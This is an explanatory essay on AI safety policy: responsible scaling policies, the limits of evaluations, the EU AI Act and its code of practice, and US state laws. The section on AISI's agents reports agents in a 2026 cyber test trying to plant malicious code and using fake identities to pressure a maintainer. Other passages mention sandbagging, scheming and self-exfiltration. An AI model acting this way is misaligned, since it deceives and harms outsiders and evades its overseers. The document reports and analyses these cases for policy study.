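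Soares described evaluations as "at least harmless" and thought they might slow the race a little or make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. But he considered company policies much less important than measures such as compute thresholds, chip monitoring and a halt to chip improvements. He also wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the danger from each company, and a plan for what governments would do if the leading companies said they could not safely continue while smaller groups were close behind.

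Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and had spent three years at MIRI, gave the fullest defence of scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into scaling policies. He supported public campaigning for a pause but thought the demand was too vague for companies or governments to act on.

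Hubinger's plan began with companies voluntarily adopting scaling policies. Models would at first be too weak to take over, and tests of their capabilities could confirm this. Governments would see the policies working and turn them into binding law. The policies would leave an explicit gap for models that might be able to take over, because nobody yet knew what evidence could show that such a model was safe. Researchers could fill the gap with a test if they learned to understand models' inner workings well enough; otherwise, companies would have to stop scaling. Hubinger also thought it made sense to agree on strict conditions early, because companies would give up uncertain future profits more readily than present ones. He wrote that even a permanent stop would probably come about this way, through thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

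ControlAI's campaign criticised Paul Christiano, among others. METR credits him with much of the thinking behind scaling policies. His post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* predicted that the policies would help lead to effective regulation. It also said that governments worried enough about the risk should already be requiring protections that would often cause temporary pauses.

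In the comments on Hubinger's post, one critic feared that governments would mistake inadequate policies for adequate ones, which would be worse than having obviously inadequate ones. Hubinger shared the worry and said it was why good policies needed advocates. Another commenter pointed to a podcast interview from the same month in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called an indefinite or fixed pause an "extreme position" that made little sense to him. Amodei could consistently hold that view and still support a pause under Anthropic's policy, which would have depended on capabilities, but his comments gave campaigners little reason to think the company saw its policy as a route to a halt.

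On 26 October, METR edited its page to say that voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It explained in a footnote that some readers had worried the page might give the opposite impression. METR and ControlAI therefore agreed that the companies' promises were not enough, but disagreed about whether those promises would help governments pass stronger rules or give them an excuse not to.

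### What tests can support

Hubinger's plan relied on tests to show that early models were too weak to be dangerous. He believed evaluators could do this reliably with careful engineering and fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart disagreed in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argued that tests give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

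They gave an example from cybersecurity of a test that badly underestimated a model. In CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart listed the assumptions a developer must make to treat a test that finds no danger as evidence of safety. Three of these assumptions concern existing models, and their plausibility depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model acting on its own.

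| Assumption | People misusing the model | The model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Possible, if they can find everything an attacker could | Much harder, because the model may notice methods that people do not |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | Possible, with enough expert knowledge | No clear way to justify it |
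| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Possible, if they have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it, because the model may underperform on purpose |

Scaling policies rest on further assumptions because they are meant to stop a company before it builds something dangerous. Evaluators look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This fails if the dangerous skill follows its precursor in less time than the interval between tests, or if the same advance produces both at once. A model probably has to learn basic programming before it can write complicated malicious code, but there is no general method for showing that one capability must precede another. Developers also need to monitor every source of improvement, including better algorithms and data, and they need forecasts with a good track record,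 which do not yet exist.

Behaviour is even harder to test than capability. Some researchers give models what looks like a chance to cause harm unnoticed. This can expose bad behaviour but can't rule it out, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that tests after training may come too late, because a company might lose control of a powerful model while training it or using it internally.

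The case against relying on tests is strong for superhuman models, but a passed test still has some value for weaker ones. Regulators of other technologies also work without proof of safety, by adding safety margins and watching for surprises. The GPT-4 Turbo result came from a single benchmark, and evaluators who spend months fine-tuning and testing a model should miss much less. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough testing could in principle rule out some kinds of misuse. When a model acts on its own, though, evaluators cannot assume that more effort will reveal what they missed, because the model may have information about its abilities that they lack.

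MIRI's researchers therefore still want testing. They recommend giving outside auditors the same access as the developers, including to versions of a model without safety training. They also want conservative red lines, which are test results that would oblige a company to halt development until it could make a principled case for safety. They expect companies under commercial pressure to look for quick fixes or claim that the science is too immature to justify stopping, so they want outsiders to be able to verify the commitments.

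*Declare and Justify* makes the more radical proposal that regulators could require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless those assumptions very probably held. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify several of them for models acting on their own, so the testing requirement, if applied honestly, would halt development of high-risk systems. This is close to the gap Hubinger wanted to leave in scaling policies. The main difference is timing, because Hubinger trusted capability tests to show when a model was still too weak for the gap to matter, and Barnett and Thiergart do not.

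In 2023 Soares had considered a similar rule requiring developers to show that they understood a model before scaling further. He thought regulators would struggle to enforce it and that it was probably not worth pursuing if it got in the way of a complete halt. The later papers focus more on improving the rules on testing, but they also warn that testing can create a false sense of security. This is much closer to ControlAI's concern than to Soares's early confidence that evaluations were harmless.

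### PauseAI and the promise made in Seoul

Campaigners have had trouble establishing what the companies promised. In its May 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) wrote that some leading labs were apparently not honouring the agreements they had made at the Bletchley summit. It later added a correction saying it was very unsure whether the labs had made or broken any specific commitments.

Google signed the written Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul and promised, with some exceptions, to be publicly transparent about how it carried them out. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not answered questions about whether AISI had tested the model, although Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models.

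PauseAI campaigned over Google's breach of the Seoul commitments, even though it wanted a halt and full compliance would still have let Google train larger models. It organised a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office and described it as its biggest yet. About 100 people signed up on the event page.

The invitation said that Google had pledged to have independent evaluators test its models before release. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes a looser pledge, to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate". Google could plausibly argue that it had kept this looser pledge, so the case against the company was stronger on transparency than on testing.

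PauseAI's British branch followed the protest with an open letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, according to the forum post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, and 60 parliamentarians from several parties had signed when the letter appeared on 29 August, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Signatories did not have to support a pause. The letter asked Google to clarify its commitment to the Seoul pledge. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), it accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", complained that the eventual model card contained no real detail about outside testing, and objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether bodies such as AISI had taken part.

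Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI". It did not say when AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. *One year of PauseAI UK* recounts that TIME established that the company had not given AISI access before the model's release. AISI's checks therefore could not have affected the decision to launch it.

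A couple of months later, Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google had shared earlier models and might have done so again without it. PauseAI UK also gained contacts in Parliament, and several signatories spoke in a debate it helped to organise that December. These gains are small compared with a pause. Still, PauseAI used a weak promise to tell legislators that voluntary commitments were failing, which is evidence that supporting such a promise does not always reassure the public.

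### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the third version of its scaling policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic argued that some of its old promises made sense only if competitors matched them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thought would harm safety. It turned some requirements, including a demanding standard for security against theft, into industry-wide recommendations.

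Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise of regular risk reports and a detailed list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match competitors' protections when these were more effective than its own and cost about the same. Outsiders would learn more about the risks, but the company no longer promised to stop if its protections were inadequate.

Anthropic had begun weakening its policy earlier. The first version, from 2023, stated that danger from other companies' models would not justify Anthropic's models being dangerous too. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without such safeguards. Commenters under Hubinger's post later quoted both passages and concluded that he had been too optimistic about what the policies would enforce.

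Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame scaling policies in 2023, supported the new version of Anthropic's policy. In a podcast interview quoted by a commenter, Karnofsky said that a promise to pause regardless of what others did was "never the intent" of scaling policies. METR's original page partly supports his account. It advised developers to reserve the right to continue if rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable danger, provided they had exhausted the alternatives and openly admitted that their own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy fits his account much less well.

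*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It admits that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Mowshowitz considers whether the company broke promises that others had relied on. That question matters to the people involved, but a pledge the company can withdraw under competition is of little use to anyone who hoped the policy would produce a halt, because competition is the main reason the company would need the pledge.

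This supports ControlAI's 2023 warning that scaling policies would leave companies free to continue, and METR's revised statement that voluntary commitments would be insufficient. Hubinger had always said that governments needed to make the policies mandatory, and he told a later critic that this was the second step of his plan. By early 2025 that critic doubted that durable rules would arrive in time and suggested that only scaling policies enforced through regulation, perhaps international, could be "pauses done right".

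The rewrite is weaker evidence for ControlAI's second claim, that the policies would make stronger action less likely. Company policies had given supporters of SB 1047 a useful reply to the industry, and Newsom did not cite company promises as his main reason for the veto. The EU's code of practice is another case in which voluntary methods may have helped shape official rules. To show that scaling policies prevented a halt, ControlAI would need evidence that governments would otherwise have been willing to impose one.

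Commenters on Mowshowitz's post also argued about MIRI's attitude. One said that a policy can be insufficient without being empty, and that Yudkowsky had accused Anthropic's management of clever public relations without singling out the scaling policy. This is a second-hand reading of views Yudkowsky expressed before the rewrite, but it fits Soares's position in 2023, when he gave Anthropic an F and still preferred its policy to Meta's.

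### AISI's agents leave the test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the AI agents being tested had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found unauthorised actions in 10 of them (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to figures quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

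Dunton (2026) writes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI had turned off some of the companies' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, and it discussed both facts when listing possible causes, Pinsent Masons reported. Because of these conditions, the runs show that the models could sometimes deceive strangers in pursuit of a task without anyone telling them to, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The test was designed to measure hacking ability but accidentally produced evidence about behaviour, which Barnett and Thiergart consider the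 hardest thing to assess.

The result supports the case for testing in one respect, because without AISI's permissive conditions the behaviour might have gone unnoticed until a customer's agent did the same thing. Those conditions resemble the access that Barnett and Thiergart recommend for auditors. Soares had hoped that evaluations would reveal the need for a shutdown sooner, and campaigners could now cite a government body's finding instead of a thought experiment.

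The incident also undermines his description of evaluations as harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents reached real targets during the test, and that AISI said the severity exceeded what it had anticipated. If evaluators cannot foresee what a model will do in their own test, they have less reason to assume they have thought of every way it could cause harm elsewhere. The good records of the other five models provide little reassurance, because an agent that behaved well in a handful of runs might behave differently in the next hundred.

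METR's original scheme relied on companies to respond when a test revealed something dangerous, while Hubinger's scheme required a government that could force them to. AISI could investigate the agents' behaviour and publish its findings, but it had no power to make Anthropic or OpenAI stop training the models.

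## The EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, some of the powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, get access to the models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its revenue or, after an especially serious breach, keep its models off the European market. AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI development and wants to stop the race to superintelligence, wrote in 2025 that companies trying to build AGI had never before faced clear safety rules with legal force.

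### What the Act requires

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. Their developers generally have duties on transparency and copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can still try to persuade the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

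The Act's training-compute threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have stopped most training at the same threshold, whereas the Act lets companies continue but requires more testing and paperwork.

None of the four duties forbids building superhuman AI. Someone could argue, as with SB 1047's "reasonable assurance", that no developer can reduce the risk from such a system enough, so the Commission should keep it off the market. That would take a bold regulator, and developers could still train the system in California even if they couldn't sell it in Europe.

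Most of the pressure on the threshold is to raise it. In July 2025, experts who had helped write the EU's guidance on these duties asked for a higher threshold and many more staff for the AI Office, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated", according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). AI Futures also wants it to rise as the frontier advances, because rules for developers who lag behind would add little safety.

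MIRI's reasoning favors lowering the threshold over time instead of raising it. In December 2025 MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold each year, far faster than the threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues had cited. At the 60-fold rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations to train would take less than 2 × 10^23 a year later. A rising threshold makes sense for a law meant to supervise whichever models lead the field, but much less for a halt, because models as capable as today's best would eventually fall below it.

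### The fight over foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The European Parliament later added rules for foundation models (large models that other companies build products on) and agreed its position in June 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). Spain, which was then chairing the talks on behalf of the member governments, proposed transparency rules for all foundation models and further requirements for "very capable" ones. It made this proposal for a negotiating session on 24 October, according to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023).

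Euronews (2023) reported that a deal seemed close by the end of October. Then France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, and the talks broke down on 10 November, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute presumed that the three governments wanted to shield European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

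Their alternative was "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Companies would publish data sheets with information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines, but companies would have some leeway over sanctions. The law would regulate AI systems and their uses, not the underlying models.

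Newsom objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds the next year. Rules about uses work well enough for software that screens job applicants, but they do little about a model that might escape its developer's control, because such a model could be dangerous before anyone had decided what to use it for.

After spending October campaigning against companies' voluntary scaling policies, ControlAI campaigned against the three governments' plan. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* gives two main reasons. The first is that developers cannot predict what their foundation models will be able to do, so an exemption would have left "the most powerful and dangerous AI unregulated". The second is that small businesses and startups building on these models would have been liable for any harm the models caused.

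The second reason was well chosen because the three governments said they were worried about holding back European companies, and far more European companies use foundation models than make them. ControlAI's account does not mention extinction, although its later campaign on superintelligence, which began in March 2025, does. The account also names no partners, so it does not show whether PauseAI or Conjecture took part.

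Other opponents of the exemption gave different reasons. Amnesty International (2023) wanted the Act to protect fundamental rights and urged governments not to give in to the technology industry. Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, warned the three leaders in an open letter that companies regulating themselves might put profit ahead of public safety. The Future of Life Institute rejected the argument that no other product is regulated at the level of the model, partly because companies such as OpenAI sell access to the models themselves.

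The negotiators reached a deal in early December that kept binding duties for the most capable models, and Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. ControlAI lists the defeat of the exemption among its achievements. Parliament, which had wanted such rules since June, and several larger organisations also opposed the exemption, so ControlAI's share of the credit is impossible to measure. The three governments still got part of what they wanted, because the heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk and companies can show compliance by following a code.

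### What the code contains on loss of control

The Act describes the duties only in general terms. Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, wrote a code of practice to explain how developers could meet them. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders helped develop it, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The Commission published the code in July 2025, before the duties took effect on 2 August.

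The code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the law, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. Companies that choose another method can expect closer scrutiny. By the time AI Futures reviewed the code in 2025, all the leading American developers except Meta had said they intended to follow it.

The code addresses loss of control much more explicitly than SB 1047 did. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, listed loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always manage, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. AI Futures noted that no company's own safety policy covered all four at the time. Developers must write detailed scenarios for each risk and have qualified outside evaluators examine every frontier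 model before release.

Developers must test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, including whether it schemes against them or deliberately performs badly in tests. Their security measures must guard against sabotage by the model and against the model copying itself out of the company's systems. If a model escapes, the developer must tell the AI Office and the relevant national governments within days. AI Futures thinks this reporting requirement matters because a government might otherwise never learn that an AI system was copying itself across the internet.

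The code also calls for numerical forecasts of when a company's models will reach the next level of risk. If companies file forecasts every year, the AI Office can check how accurate the earlier ones were and begin to build the track record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing.

A company's evaluations and safety practices must be "at least state-of-the-art", which roughly means as good as those of its peers. AI Futures hopes that whenever one company improves, the EU will be able to make the others catch up. But the standard is relative, like the comparison with similar developers in SB 1047's jury instructions. If no company can reliably detect a model that hides its abilities, the best available test may satisfy the code and still miss the danger. Each company also defines the risk levels in its own framework, which gives it a large say in what counts as too dangerous.

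The code partly bears out Hubinger's 2023 prediction that governments would turn scaling policies into law, since it requires safety frameworks similar to those companies had already written, but more extensive. ControlAI had therefore defended the legal basis for a tougher version of the policies it had campaigned against. This is consistent if its main complaint was that companies wrote and enforced their own rules. But ControlAI had also objected to any official endorsement of further scaling, and the code allows scaling to continue.

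### Who commented on the code

It is hard to find a submission from MIRI on the code. The page for MIRI's Technical Governance Team lists comments on three American documents. In one comment, the team told the US AI Safety Institute to put more emphasis on how uncertain capability tests are and to use less optimistic language. In another, it suggested that official American guidance on generative AI add risks from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

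The European code already covers those risks, so it contains at least one thing MIRI had asked for elsewhere. It is unknown whether MIRI thinks the code handles them well. In November 2025 the team called an American bill on evaluating AI risk "an exciting step", so a general lack of interest in partial measures would not explain the apparent silence. The team may have chosen to spend its time on the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

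Other people worried about advanced AI did try to influence the European rules. In *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one contributor urged readers to answer a Commission consultation and wanted safety standards that went beyond documentation, such as continuous monitoring and commitments to research how models work inside.

Among those close to the four groups' view, AI Futures gave the most detailed verdict on the code, calling it "an incremental but important step". Its first recommendation to AI companies is to coordinate with each other and with governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Its second choice is planning and transparency, and it supports the code because the code requires both.

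AI Futures also explains why the code may fail when it is needed most. The EU's leverage depends on companies wanting to sell their models in Europe. AI Futures expects that as companies get closer to AGI, their best models will become more expensive to run and more valuable inside the company, where they can speed up AI research. Companies would then release fewer of them, and the AI Office would receive fewer reports. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue would do little to deter a company that had bet everything on AGI and barely cared about revenue. Such a company might refuse to pay on grounds of national security, or leave the EU.

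AI Futures replies that some of the benefits would last. Companies would probably keep the safety teams, risk models and security measures they had built to comply, and the American government could ask for the documents in an emergency. This defence is reasonable if careful preparation can prevent disaster. But MIRI expects no second chance after the first serious failure, and in its view even better-prepared companies would be attempting something that nobody knows how to do. The documents would be more useful to MIRI if they led a government to intervene.

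### The Omnibus and PauseAI in Brussels

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendments mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in employment decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028. The separate duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, as planned.

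Amnesty International and eight other organisations urged lawmakers to reject the Omnibus because it weakened protections for fundamental rights. None of the four groups that want a halt is among them, and a statement by PauseAI on the Omnibus is hard to find. This may be because a delay to rules on hiring software has little to do with extinction, but the groups' opinion of the delay is unknown.

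On 23 February 2026, during the negotiations, PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament in Brussels, followed by a demonstration of about 100 people outside. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the politicians there that the AI Act mattered but "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence.

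The invitation to the demonstration similarly praised the EU's leadership on the Act and added, "Now it must go further." PauseAI asked the EU to start negotiations on a global treaty to pause frontier development until safety research had made demonstrable progress. It also asked for monitoring of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and enforceable red lines before any further scaling. The Act already requires evaluations, so the demand for them would extend existing law.

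PauseAI said the Act was both valuable and inadequate. ControlAI defended one part of the Act in 2023, but in its account of that campaign it does not call the whole law inadequate or explain how the defence fitted with a demand for a halt.

A group in ControlAI's position had good reasons to oppose the exemption. The negotiators were likely to pass some kind of AI Act whatever campaigners said, so the practical choice was between an Act with duties on the most capable models and one without them. A group could prefer the first without calling it sufficient. This choice was easier than Yudkowsky's over the 2023 letter, because opposing an exemption does not suggest to the public that the rest of the law is enough.

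The legitimation argument also supported keeping the duties. An AI Act that exempted the most powerful models could have given people the impression that Europe had dealt with AI when it had left out the part that worried these groups most. A group that feared such false reassurance therefore had a reason to oppose the exemption, even if it expected little from the duties themselves.

The conference offers some support for the stepping-stone argument. PauseAI reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, said political momentum was building towards a moratorium on AI development, and that her colleague Brando Benifei called loss of control a real threat. But PauseAI was reporting on its own event, and the politicians who attended were probably more sympathetic than most. In the remarks PauseAI published, neither of them said that the AI Act had changed their mind.

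Fournes argued that Europe could help bring about a pause even without initial American support, as it had with the Paris climate agreement. He pointed out that the chips used to train frontier models depend on lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, with optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. This leverage would last longer than the AI Act's, because a company that had stopped selling models in Europe would still need new chips. But the Act gives the Commission no control over the machines, and restricting their export would not affect chips that companies already own.

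## State transparency laws and the fight over federal preemption

In 2024, the EU adopted binding rules for the most capable models, while Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left California without any. Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Senator Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with related laws, while the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from making such laws.

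### A lighter law for California

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 would have. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach" in its September analysis of the bill.

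SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition addresses loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did.

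SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also abandon a commitment if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore allow the kind of change Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

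The bill was stricter two months before it passed. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. By September the legislature had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the bill's requirements. It had also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers. The final bill also contained a small preemption of its own, which stopped California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

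Another late change, which narrowed the incidents developers must report, may matter more to anyone worried about loss of control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The July text counted any theft or escape of a model's weights as such an incident, but the September text counts a theft, an escape or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If an AI agent broke out and hacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026, the developer might not have to report it if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

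SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls this requirement the first of its kind in the world. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. MIRI's researchers have warned that a company could lose control of a model before releasing it, so these two requirements are probably the most useful parts of SB 53 from MIRI's point of view. But the law gives the state no power to stop the work described in the summaries.

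Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Without a law, it argued, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That is a sensible reason to pass the bill, and Anthropic's description of existing practices also shows that the law would change little at a company that already published safety documents.

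### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finalized. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) reported that the act would prohibit the release of models that posed a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The bill therefore kept one of SB 1047's strongest rules.

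The bill then waited months for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on an online forum, asked New Yorkers to urge her not to weaken it to the level of California's SB 53. The post described even the stronger version as "excessively basic" regulation that should have existed years earlier. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53.

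| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule | Prohibited | No rule |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

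Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, includes the audit requirement that California had removed, with annual audits starting in 2028. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, it was the first American law to require outside safety auditors. Audits make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it. But if auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

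### The supporters on the register

The California committee's September analysis ends with a list of organisations that had taken a position on SB 53. It has 56 entries in support, three of which are for Encode under different names. The supporters include Anthropic, several unions, parents' groups, the University of California and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Five organisations opposed the bill outright, and four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

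Three of the supporters are close to the groups that want a halt: the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction; the AI Futures Project; and the Future of Life Institute, which promoted its call to prohibit superintelligence shortly after SB 53 passed. Evidently, an organisation can want developers to stop and still endorse a law that only requires them to explain what they are doing.

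MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI are not on the SB 53 register, but that does not mean they opposed the bill. PauseAI US campaigned for SB 1047 and was missing from the committee's register for that bill too. Some of the listed supporters of SB 53 may have been endorsing an earlier version, which had audits and a larger penalty. The committee noted that the latest amendments had gone into print late the previous week and that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions.

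Statements by PauseAI US on SB 53 or RAISE are hard to find. The group may have helped without publishing anything, or it may have judged that SB 53 needed less help than SB 1047 had because it came out of the governor's working group. We can't determine from the register what MIRI, ControlAI or Stop AI thought of SB 53, and it is irrelevant to their views on RAISE or SB 315.

### The ten-year moratorium

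In May 2025, while these bills were pending, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ban on state AI regulation to the Republicans' main budget bill. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with a few exceptions, such as laws that apply to everyone. The Institute for Law & AI compared it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. A version of that act as broad as the AI ban would have stopped states from regulating aeroplanes at all.

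PauseAI US responded on 15 May, when Elmore and De Simone (2025), in *[urgent] Americans*, asked readers to call both their senators every day until Congress removed the provision. Their call script warned that leading experts thought AI might cause mass harm within a few years and that states would be unable to protect people for a decade. They also wanted senators to object under the Byrd Rule, which is meant to keep non-budget items out of budget bills. A commenter who followed the legislation closely doubted that daily calls about procedure would change minds and recommended arguing about the substance.

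Elmore and De Simone wrote that stopping states from regulating AI might be acceptable "if we could trust Congress to meaningfully regulate it instead", but they did not trust Congress to do so. The moratorium would have removed state laws without putting federal ones in their place. In the comments on the post, one of the organisers added that AI companies wanted a single "bottleneck they control", and compared them to the farming and pesticide lobbies, which also prefer to contest regulation at the federal level.

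Stop AI protested outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco later that month. One member, Sam Kirchner, told ABC7 News that the group's main demand was to "permanently ban" AGI and artificial superintelligence. The headline of the station's report, *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (2025), described the protest as a call for regulation. In the same report, Wiener promoted his bill to protect whistleblowers and criticised the moratorium. Neither Kirchner nor Bill Lo, the other protester quoted, mentioned the bill or the moratorium, so the report does not show Stop AI's position on either.

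A viewer could easily have thought the protesters were there to support Wiener. Yudkowsky withheld his signature in 2023 to avoid that kind of misunderstanding. But Stop AI stated its demand about as plainly as possible, and the headline still made it sound more modest. Refusing to endorse weak measures may therefore give a group less control over its public message than Yudkowsky assumed.

The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, attributes the removal to heavy media scrutiny and opposition from both parties. PauseAI US was one of many groups that had asked for this result, and such a lopsided vote does not indicate how much its calls mattered.

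### The executive order and the bills in Congress

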